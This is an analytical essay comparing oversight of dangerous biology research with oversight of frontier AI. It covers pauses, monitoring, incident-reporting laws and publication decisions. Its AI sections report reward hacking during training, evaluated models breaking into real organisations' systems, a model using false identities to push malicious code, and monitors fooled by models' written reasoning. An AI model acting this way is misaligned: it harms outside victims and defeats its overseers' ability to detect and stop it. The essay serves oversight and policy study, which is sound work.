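As with the earlier successful pauses, few groups had to agree, since only a handful of companies could have trained a model beyond GPT-4, but the other conditions were poor. The companies had no common funder. The threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and there was no agreed test of a model's power. The heads of the leading AI companies also did not sign the letter, whereas the scientists who led the H5N1 studies had signed their own moratorium.

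The letter did help bring the subject into politics. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter, since the success of ChatGPT had already made governments pay attention.

In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely. This is closer to the mirror-life approach, because it would impose restraint before the technology exists. But companies are already competing to build superintelligence, and the models they sell along the way are extremely valuable, while work towards a mirror bacterium has produced nothing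 of comparable value.

### Halt conditions in safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer can promise in advance to stop work if a model reaches a certain level of danger before suitable safeguards are ready. This kind of pause has a narrower trigger than the one the 2023 letter called for, and it has a natural end, since work can resume once the safeguards exist. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

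Anthropic's first framework, of September 2023, contained the clearest pause commitment. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of the safeguards it had specified for them. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

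OpenAI's April 2025 framework still includes a halt. If a model reaches "Critical", the higher of two levels, in any tracked risk, OpenAI should stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At the "High" level, the safeguards mainly have to be ready before release. But the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

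These exceptions are understandable, but they remove much of the promise's value, because a company is most likely to need a halt condition when the competition is close, which is when the exceptions apply. Each company can also cite the others as a reason not to halt. The September 2026 accord would have been a natural place to set a common condition, but none of its four parts specifies when a company must stop.

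### Rivals who continue

Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) make the same objection about biology in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*. They argue that an American pause cannot bind other countries and may give hostile states or groups an opportunity to pull ahead. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, is the obvious precedent, but the Soviet government would have been very unlikely to cancel it even if American scientists had not paused their work in 1974.

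The objection is stronger for AI because the leading models are so close together. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and stops for six months. If the competitor keeps going at the same speed, the company will restart two months behind. The world gains at most four months, the time the competitor needs to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the competitor is also less careful, even that gain may not be worth having. A pause by one company therefore makes sense mainly when its model is dangerous in a way that a competitor's would not be, for example because the company's security is poor.

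A joint pause avoids this problem, but each participant needs to know that the others have stopped. Chip suppliers could notice a large training run, but small experiments that improve training methods are much harder to see, so a company could continue them during a pause. American companies might worry that an agreement among competitors to stop work would break competition law, so they would probably want the government to authorise it. Including China would take an agreement between governments, with some way for each side to inspect the other's data centres.

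Even a pause that everyone observes could make the restart more dangerous. If developers keep buying chips and improving their methods, so that the effective computing power available for training doubles every six months, the first model trained after a one-year pause could use four times as much as the last one trained before it. Reviewers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate scale. One remedy is to raise the limit on training compute in steps, with tests after each.

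### When a pause is worth its cost

The case for pausing is that an unnecessary pause loses time, money and perhaps some useful discoveries, while the escape of a pandemic strain that a pause would have prevented could kill millions of people. Even at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a 0.01% annual chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people means an expected 1,000 deaths per laboratory each year, and few flu experiments could plausibly save that many. A pause can also get people to write rules they had been putting off. The United States had no general policy for enhanced pandemic pathogens before the flu researchers stopped work, and P3CO might never have existed without the funding pause.

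By the same arithmetic, a pause can do more harm than good if it stops the wrong work. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, according to figures the Treatment Action Group cites. If the suspended research would eventually have cut that by 1%, each year of delay would mean about 13,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether it would have, but the risk of an outbreak from such a slow-spreading, treatable disease was small. A pause can also stop the research that would show whether the danger is real. This is a particular problem in AI because safety researchers may need a capable model to study how it fails.

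Whether a pause is a good tool therefore depends mostly on how well someone can define what should stop. The 2014 pause was defensible because it covered three kinds of virus with pandemic potential and allowed exemptions. The 2025 suspensions are much harder to defend because they included antibody studies, reportedly left out some work on dangerous viruses, and have continued for more than a year past the deadline for the rules meant to replace them.

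For frontier AI, a general halt with no end date would repeat the worst features of the 2025 suspensions on a far larger scale, and no funder could enforce it. A more promising design is for the leading developers to agree beforehand on a few test results that would make all of them stop training more capable models, and on the safeguards that would let them continue. Someone other than the developers would have to run the tests, because otherwise a company that wanted to continue could decide that its own model had passed.

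## Supervision while research is under way

After reviewers approve a project, or a pause ends, someone still has to watch the work, because research often departs from its plan. Results can be unexpected. In 2001, Australian scientists who hoped to make mice infertile reported that their altered mousepox virus had instead killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Aims also change. The Boston University team made its Omicron hybrid under a protocol that predated Omicron. The scientist who wrote the safety plan for a five-year grant may have left by the third year, and a successor may never have read the plan.

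AI training produces surprises too. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff took this as a sign of reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task properly). They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A panel that read the training plan beforehand could not have predicted those notes.

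### How supervisors follow a project

The cheapest tool is the progress report, which NIH requires from its grantees every year. A funder can learn from it that a project has changed direction, but the information may be months old, and the scientist being supervised writes the report.

A stop rule is a faster form of supervision. The funder and the scientist agree in advance on what result would be worrying, and the scientist promises to stop and tell someone if it appears. The rule works best if the result is measurable and the deadline for reporting it is definite, since a scientist with an exciting finding has a strong incentive to run one more experiment first.

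Inspectors can check things that a report leaves out, such as freezers, entry logs and laboratory notebooks. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects laboratories before it registers them or renews a registration, which lasts at most three years. But a laboratory can look very different on the day of a visit from how it looks on other days. An inspector who checks locks and airflow may also learn little about what the experiments have found.

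Incident reports cover accidents, thefts and other failures. A registered laboratory must tell the select-agent program immediately if it discovers the loss, theft or release of a listed agent, and file a form within seven days. These reports are made only if someone notices the problem and is willing to admit it.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses, eventually worth about $3.7 million. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out experiments. In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), auditors at the HHS Office of Inspector General reconstructed how NIH and EcoHealth had supervised the work.

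Supervision worked at first. In May 2016 staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute read EcoHealth's second annual progress report on the grant, thought the research might fall under the funding pause then in force, and asked EcoHealth to explain. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses, which combined parts of different coronaviruses, were highly unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew much better than expected, inform NIH and help decide what to do next. NIH accepted this in July and decided that the pause did not apply.

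In 2018, after P3CO had replaced the pause, NIH reviewed the grant again and decided that P3CO did not apply either. In the terms for the fifth year, NIH also required EcoHealth to notify it immediately if an experiment produced a virus that outgrew the natural strains by more than one log (a factor of ten). Further work on such a virus might need a P3CO review.

The grant's fifth year ended on May 31, 2019, and the progress report was due by the end of September. EcoHealth began a report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 3, 2021. Departmental rules required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but NIH took almost 22 months. In the meantime, NIH terminated the grant, reinstated it, suspended it, and sent EcoHealth long lists of questions about Wuhan, but did not ask for the overdue report.

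When NIH staff finally read the report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the one-log limit. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with a hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus. The auditors did not assess the science themselves.

EcoHealth disputed both the lateness and the breach. It told the auditors that it had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's system had locked it out because the grant had just been renewed, and that NIH had not returned its calls. The auditors found that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report that month, but saw no evidence that it had complained about access. Renewal did not remove the duty to report. Lauer (2021), NIH's deputy director for outside research, explained in a letter to EcoHealth that applicants for renewal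 must file an interim report, which then counts as the annual report for the final year.

On the breach, EcoHealth said that NIH had misread the experiment, and that it had already included the result in its fourth-year report, filed on time in 2018. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how, or how soon, EcoHealth should notify it. If EcoHealth is right, NIH staff had the result in 2018 and did nothing about it.

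In November 2021 NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind both reports, which might have settled the matter. EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute, which did not supply them. EcoHealth's contracts gave it the right to examine those records, and its staff had met Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019. But NIH had no direct relationship with the institute, and EcoHealth had no practical way to enforce its contracts in China once cooperation ended. It would have been much easier to ask for copies of the notebooks with each annual report while EcoHealth and the institute were still on good terms.

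NIH ended the Wuhan part of the grant in August 2022. For the rest of the grant, it required progress reports and on-site inspections of EcoHealth's partners every six months. It restarted the grant in 2023 without the Wuhan institute, which HHS barred from federal funding for ten years that September. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding, citing many of the failures the auditors had described. In January 2025, more than five years after the original deadline for the fifth-year report, HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years.

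How COVID-19 began remains unresolved. The auditors did not investigate it, and NIH told them it did not believe that either experiment was connected with the pandemic or the virus that caused it. The missing notebooks are a reason to distrust the supervision of this grant, whatever the origin of the pandemic.

The auditors recommended that NIH define "immediate notification", and NIH promised to act within 90 days of the audit's publication. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the recommendation as still open.

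### The 2026 rule: halt and notify within 24 hours

The federal policy of July 2026 sets the deadline that EcoHealth's grant lacked. If at any time federally funded research may meet the definition of DGOF, the lead scientist must halt it immediately, then notify the funding agency, the institution's review entity (IRE) and the institution's official responsible for DGOF questions within 24 hours. These requirements apply whether or not the ITPRB, the national board, reviewed the project beforehand.

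The U.S. Government policy also covers less alarming changes. A scientist whose funded project begins to look like potential DGOF should stop work, do an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE, and inform the agency. If the board has already reviewed the project, the scientist should stop work when new results or changed circumstances raise the risk, so that the agency can decide whether the safety plan needs revision. The policy sets no deadline for telling the agency in these cases. Scientists must also tell the agency if their aims, key staff or partner institutions change.

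Under the 24-hour rule, EcoHealth could not have argued that an annual report was soon enough. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern, so the Wuhan arrangement could not recur with federal money. But the new rule is vaguer about when to stop. EcoHealth's grant set a numerical limit that a technician could check. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who finds that a virus grows 15 times better than its parent has to judge whether the result could also cause serious harm to society. An IRE could remove much of this doubt by writing a numerical limit into each project's safety plan.

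The agency, unlike the scientist, has no deadline for responding to a notice, so a scientist who reports a false alarm could lose months of work. One who fails to recognise real DGOF research can lose federal funding, so most will probably report the clear cases, but deciding whether to report a doubtful result is harder. Scientists would risk less by reporting honestly if low-risk work could restart unless the agency objected within a fixed period, such as two weeks.

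### Dangers before an AI model is released

An AI company can lose control of a model long before selling it, most simply if someone steals the weights. By April 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features.

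Internal deployment is a second source of danger, because an AI agent's mistake or harmful action on a company's own systems could damage the company or affect outsiders. Anthropic found that ordinary access controls were no longer enough for the way it used such agents. It now isolates or filters the most autonomous ones and has software review their changes to its infrastructure before they take effect. Much of its other monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so it helps investigators but cannot stop an action in progress.

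The most dangerous version of a model may be the one used in safety tests. A released model normally has filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers switch those filters off and give the model a difficult target to find out what the model itself can do.

Companies sometimes stop work at this stage. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month because its staff could no longer vet new tasks as fast as colleagues produced them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including ones that let a model cheat, and returned those tasks to training only after they were repaired. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

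### The testing incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests on July 23, the first day of the search, and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15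 outside systems installed within about an hour.

Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic had relied on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment, and generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. It reported that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to end it.

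The first search also missed an incident from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit evaluator it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although a Claude model may share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

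By September Anthropic had also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept treating the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. A closer study found that this reasoning was biased. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, had good evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed its run with stronger hints of this, it continued to attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

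This matters for supervision because many monitors check a model's reasoning for bad intentions. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when run on the old records, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. NIH faced a similar problem when it had to rely on EcoHealth's account of an experiment without the notebooks. Supervisors need a record, such as network traffic, that does not depend on the explanation they are checking.

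The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

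AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had relied on general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some tasks also contained errors that made them appear impossible for the agent to complete within the rules. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

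| Incidents | When they happened | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30 |
| A fourth in Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | September 9 |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28, 2026 | AISI security staff, July 28 | August 4 |

Anthropic and AISI published their first accounts within about a week of discovery, faster than in the EcoHealth case. Most of Anthropic's delay came before discovery, when nobody was looking, and for the January incident that period lasted at least six months.

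Both organisations have since tightened their tests. Anthropic asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every test. It also asked them to confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and run a live monitor that can end the test. These conditions are sensible, and Anthropic can withhold its models from a tester that ignores them, which gives it more leverage over its partners than EcoHealth had over Wuhan. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard in cyber tests. In October, AISI (2026) stated the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

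Better-behaved models would help, but they cannot yet replace containment. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. AISI's researchers also replayed their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

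METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents should provide a more independent account. Its agreement gives it wide access to records and lets Anthropic's employees tell it confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and METR and Anthropic must both agree to any extension, whereas an inspector general can audit a federal agency without the agency's consent.

### What the law requires developers to report

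California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Like a progress report, this summary has the weakness that the company writes it.

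The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusions that Anthropic described would probably not qualify, since they injured nobody and the company found no attempt to hide them.

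New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the law covered, and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders.

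The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to assess their most capable models throughout the models' life, with further tests at points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They also agree to report serious incidents within two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category is much closer to what happened in 2026 than anything in California's definition.

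| Rule | What a developer or scientist must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US biology policy, 2026 | Research that may be DGOF | 24 hours |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
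| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Dangerous capability, breach or safety incident | 7 days |

The AI deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so even a 24-hour limit would have made little difference to an intrusion that went unnoticed for months. Duties to monitor high-risk tests as they run and to keep complete records would have helped more. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts.

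### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers safety tests, because it does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this puts the 2026 tests outside the Act. Anthropic says all four incidents occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before release, which supports that argument.

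The stronger of the two main replies is that the Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from their "development", as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The other reply is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the models did attack real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and this doesn't fit a simulation that someone connected to the internet by mistake very well.

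A sensible compromise would be to exempt the experiment itself but not a failure to contain it. The exemption exists so that researchers can test systems without first proving them ready for customers, and they can still do that if their company has to contain the tests. However, the text does not make this distinction, and a court might decline to add it. Other EU law still applies to exempt research, including rules against breaking into computer systems, though those rules usually require intent.

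The European Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The investigations could lead to fines. Besides relying on the exemption, the companies could argue that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on August 2, after OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and all four incidents that Anthropic found in its own tests.

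## Decisions to publish results or release model weights

Nobody can undo a publication or the download of a model, whereas a supervisor can halt an experiment and restart it later. Journal editors and the researchers or developers themselves usually make the decisions at this stage, and a government can often do little more than advise them.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with NIH funding wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on human flu much as people do. In Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's team altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between cages. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team gave the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic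 an altered surface protein from H5N1, and this hybrid also spread between ferrets.

The argument over publishing the results lasted about nine months:

1. In September 2011 Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.
2. The US government asked its biosecurity board, the NSABB, to read both manuscripts. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.
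3. In January 2012 the lead authors and other flu researchers paused such work.
4. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, made up mostly of flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.
5. In late March the NSABB read revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes to the text.
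6. The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology. Fouchier objected, but he applied for a licence and received it in April.
7. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The revised papers were clearer about the danger. Fouchier, for instance, explained that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. But the second vote was controversial. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

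The board's first plan also had a practical flaw. Laboratories that watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses needed the missing details, but many were abroad, and the government had no system for giving the details to them alone. In practice, the journals could either publish the details or withhold them from almost everyone. The National Academies describe the legal obstacles to sharing them selectively. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government restricts federally funded basic research by classifying it, and classified details could hardly go to foreign health laboratories. If an agency held the details unclassified, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applied. Sending the deleted passages to a foreign scientist might also have required an export licence.

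### Why the review came too late

The altered viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison when the board gave its advice, and deleting methods from a paper could not keep them from escaping. Much of the information had also spread, because Fouchier had spoken at a conference and editors and referees had read the manuscripts. Even a laboratory that knew only that the experiments had worked would have had a good reason to try them.

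A refusal is also hardest on scientists at this point, because it takes away the main reward for years of work that a funder has approved and paid for. The National Academies concluded that intervening early is more appropriate and probably more effective.

The First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to stop people from communicating the results of research it did not fund, according to the National Academies. The government has more leeway over research it funds, but how much is uncertain. It is also unsettled whether the same protection covers an AI model's weights, because weights are a working tool as well as information.

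The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and journals eventually published all of them.

| Manuscripts | Reached the board | Advice | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on the 1918 pandemic flu virus | September 2005 | Publish, with more on the benefits to public health | *Science* and *Nature* |
| One on the genomes of smallpox viruses | November 2005 | Publish, with added context | *Science* |
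| One on an anthrax vaccine tested in guinea pigs | November 2011 | Correct the scientific flaws and reduce the chance of sensational coverage | *Vaccine* |
| Two on H5N1 in ferrets | November 2011 | Withhold the methods; later, publish after revision | *Nature* and *Science* |

The journals did not always follow the advice. *Science* published its 1918 flu paper without the text changes the board had suggested. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserved a thoughtful hearing but could not order a journal to reject a paper merely because they found it sensitive.

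Withholding details is easier when researchers choose to do it and know what would change their minds. In 2013, scientists at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but withheld its genetic information because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against its toxin. Later tests found that existing antitoxins worked, which removed the main reason for secrecy, but no comparable discovery could have settled the H5N1 dispute.

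### Horsepox

A Canadian team avoided nearly every earlier check. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built horsepox, a virus that has probably died out in nature, from DNA they ordered by post for about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, so instructions for making it would also help someone make smallpox. Smallpox killed about 30% of those who caught it before vaccination eradicated it, and its genome is publicly available.

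US policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) did not cover the project, because its funding was private, the laboratory was in Canada and horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the result in November 2016, after the work was done, and the press reported it the following July.

*Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper. *Science* judged that it offered too little new biological knowledge to justify the burden of handling dual-use research. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after sending it to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans maintained that the methods were not secret and that the world needed to know that someone could do this. Critics replied that he could have warned governments without publishing a guide.

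The *PLOS ONE* committee did its job, and its decision was defensible given how much was already public. But two earlier refusals had only delayed publication. A strict policy at one journal therefore does little for safety unless other journals have one too.

### How often journals object

Journals almost never refuse a paper on security grounds. In 2002, the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) received nearly 14,000 manuscripts. They gave extra screening to 313 that involved select agents, and ASM's publications board looked more closely at two. In 2017, ASM told the National Academies that only 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to nine of its journals each year mentioned any of the 15 DURC agents, and that it had rejected none solely because of dual-use concerns.

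Other journals look less closely. In a 2011 study, David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals. Of the 155 that replied, fewer than one in ten had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6% had reviewed any in the previous five years. The National Academies found in 2017 that journals had no shared policy and that editors had no systematic way to ask US government experts for guidance.

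These figures probably mean both that dangerous manuscripts are rare and that editors do not recognise them. An editor who searched for the 15 listed agents would have missed both the horsepox paper and the Australian mousepox paper of 2001. Nobody collects data across journals on papers that editors rejected or changed for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous papers editors catch.

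The federal policy of July 2026 changes little here, because it only invites journals to set up their own review. Journals that already take the problem seriously will probably do so, and an author they reject can submit to a journal that has not.

### The unilateralist's curse

The horsepox paper is an example of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take an action alone, the action happens if even one thinks it is a good idea. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic group, even if its judgement is worse than everyone else's.

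Suppose ten laboratories have each discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%, although every laboratory is right nine times out of ten. With five laboratories it would be 41%, and with twenty 88%. The real figure may be lower, because laboratories that read the same evidence will often reach the same conclusion.

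If publication instead needed the support of at least six of the ten, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position should take into account that others have held back, and sometimes defer to them even if it disagrees.

Giving every group a veto would cause the opposite problem. If the method were harmless and each of ten laboratories had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it. A vote or a shared reviewer avoids both extremes, but the groups have to know about one another. Competing laboratories often do not, and AI companies may know only that a rival is close.

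### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce spam and false news, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Staged release gives outsiders time to study a weaker version, and the developer can stop if something goes wrong. However, it delays access to the full model only until someone else releases an equivalent. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

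Some researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and making the model harder to study. They were largely right about the model, which was harmless by the standards of 2026. Delaying the release was still worth trying, because a developer that has never delayed one will find it harder to do so when the danger is real.

### Conference papers

Academic AI researchers usually publish through conferences. The large ones ask for ethics statements and let reviewers refer a troubling paper to ethics specialists. Careful biology journals do roughly the same, with the same weakness that the review can come too late. Many AI researchers post their paper and code online before the conference has decided.

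Researchers may also give misuse little thought. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, with 48 complete responses. Although 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, respondents most often said they took no steps (31.8%). They mostly considered misuse while choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper.

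The survey is small, old and mostly European and North American, so its percentages are only a rough guide. But it suggests that a checklist at submission would at least make some authors consider the question. Kaffee and colleagues propose a short one and point out that harms are often easier to see once the code or model exists.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer block requests or watch for misuse, so any protection has to be built into the model. Because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, some developers try to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge.

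Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, aiming not to extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

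The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since a model that understands how software works can often see how to break it. Removing that skill would make the model useless to most customers. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which lets others see how little the filter achieved.

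Dangerous biological data should be easier to separate from the rest, because a model can be useful for most biology without training on dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts that other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses. The altered model had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. The filter had made misuse harder, but it could not stop people from adding the missing data.

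A better test before release is to train the model further for harmful tasks, as a malicious user would, and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level in its safety framework. Such a test can still underestimate the danger, because people will keep inventing better training methods after the weights are out.

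Many developers of biological models do much less. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. That percentage is based on few tools, but the analysis also found no correlation between how open a tool was and how useful it would be for misuse, so developers were apparently not restricting access more tightly for the more dangerous tools.

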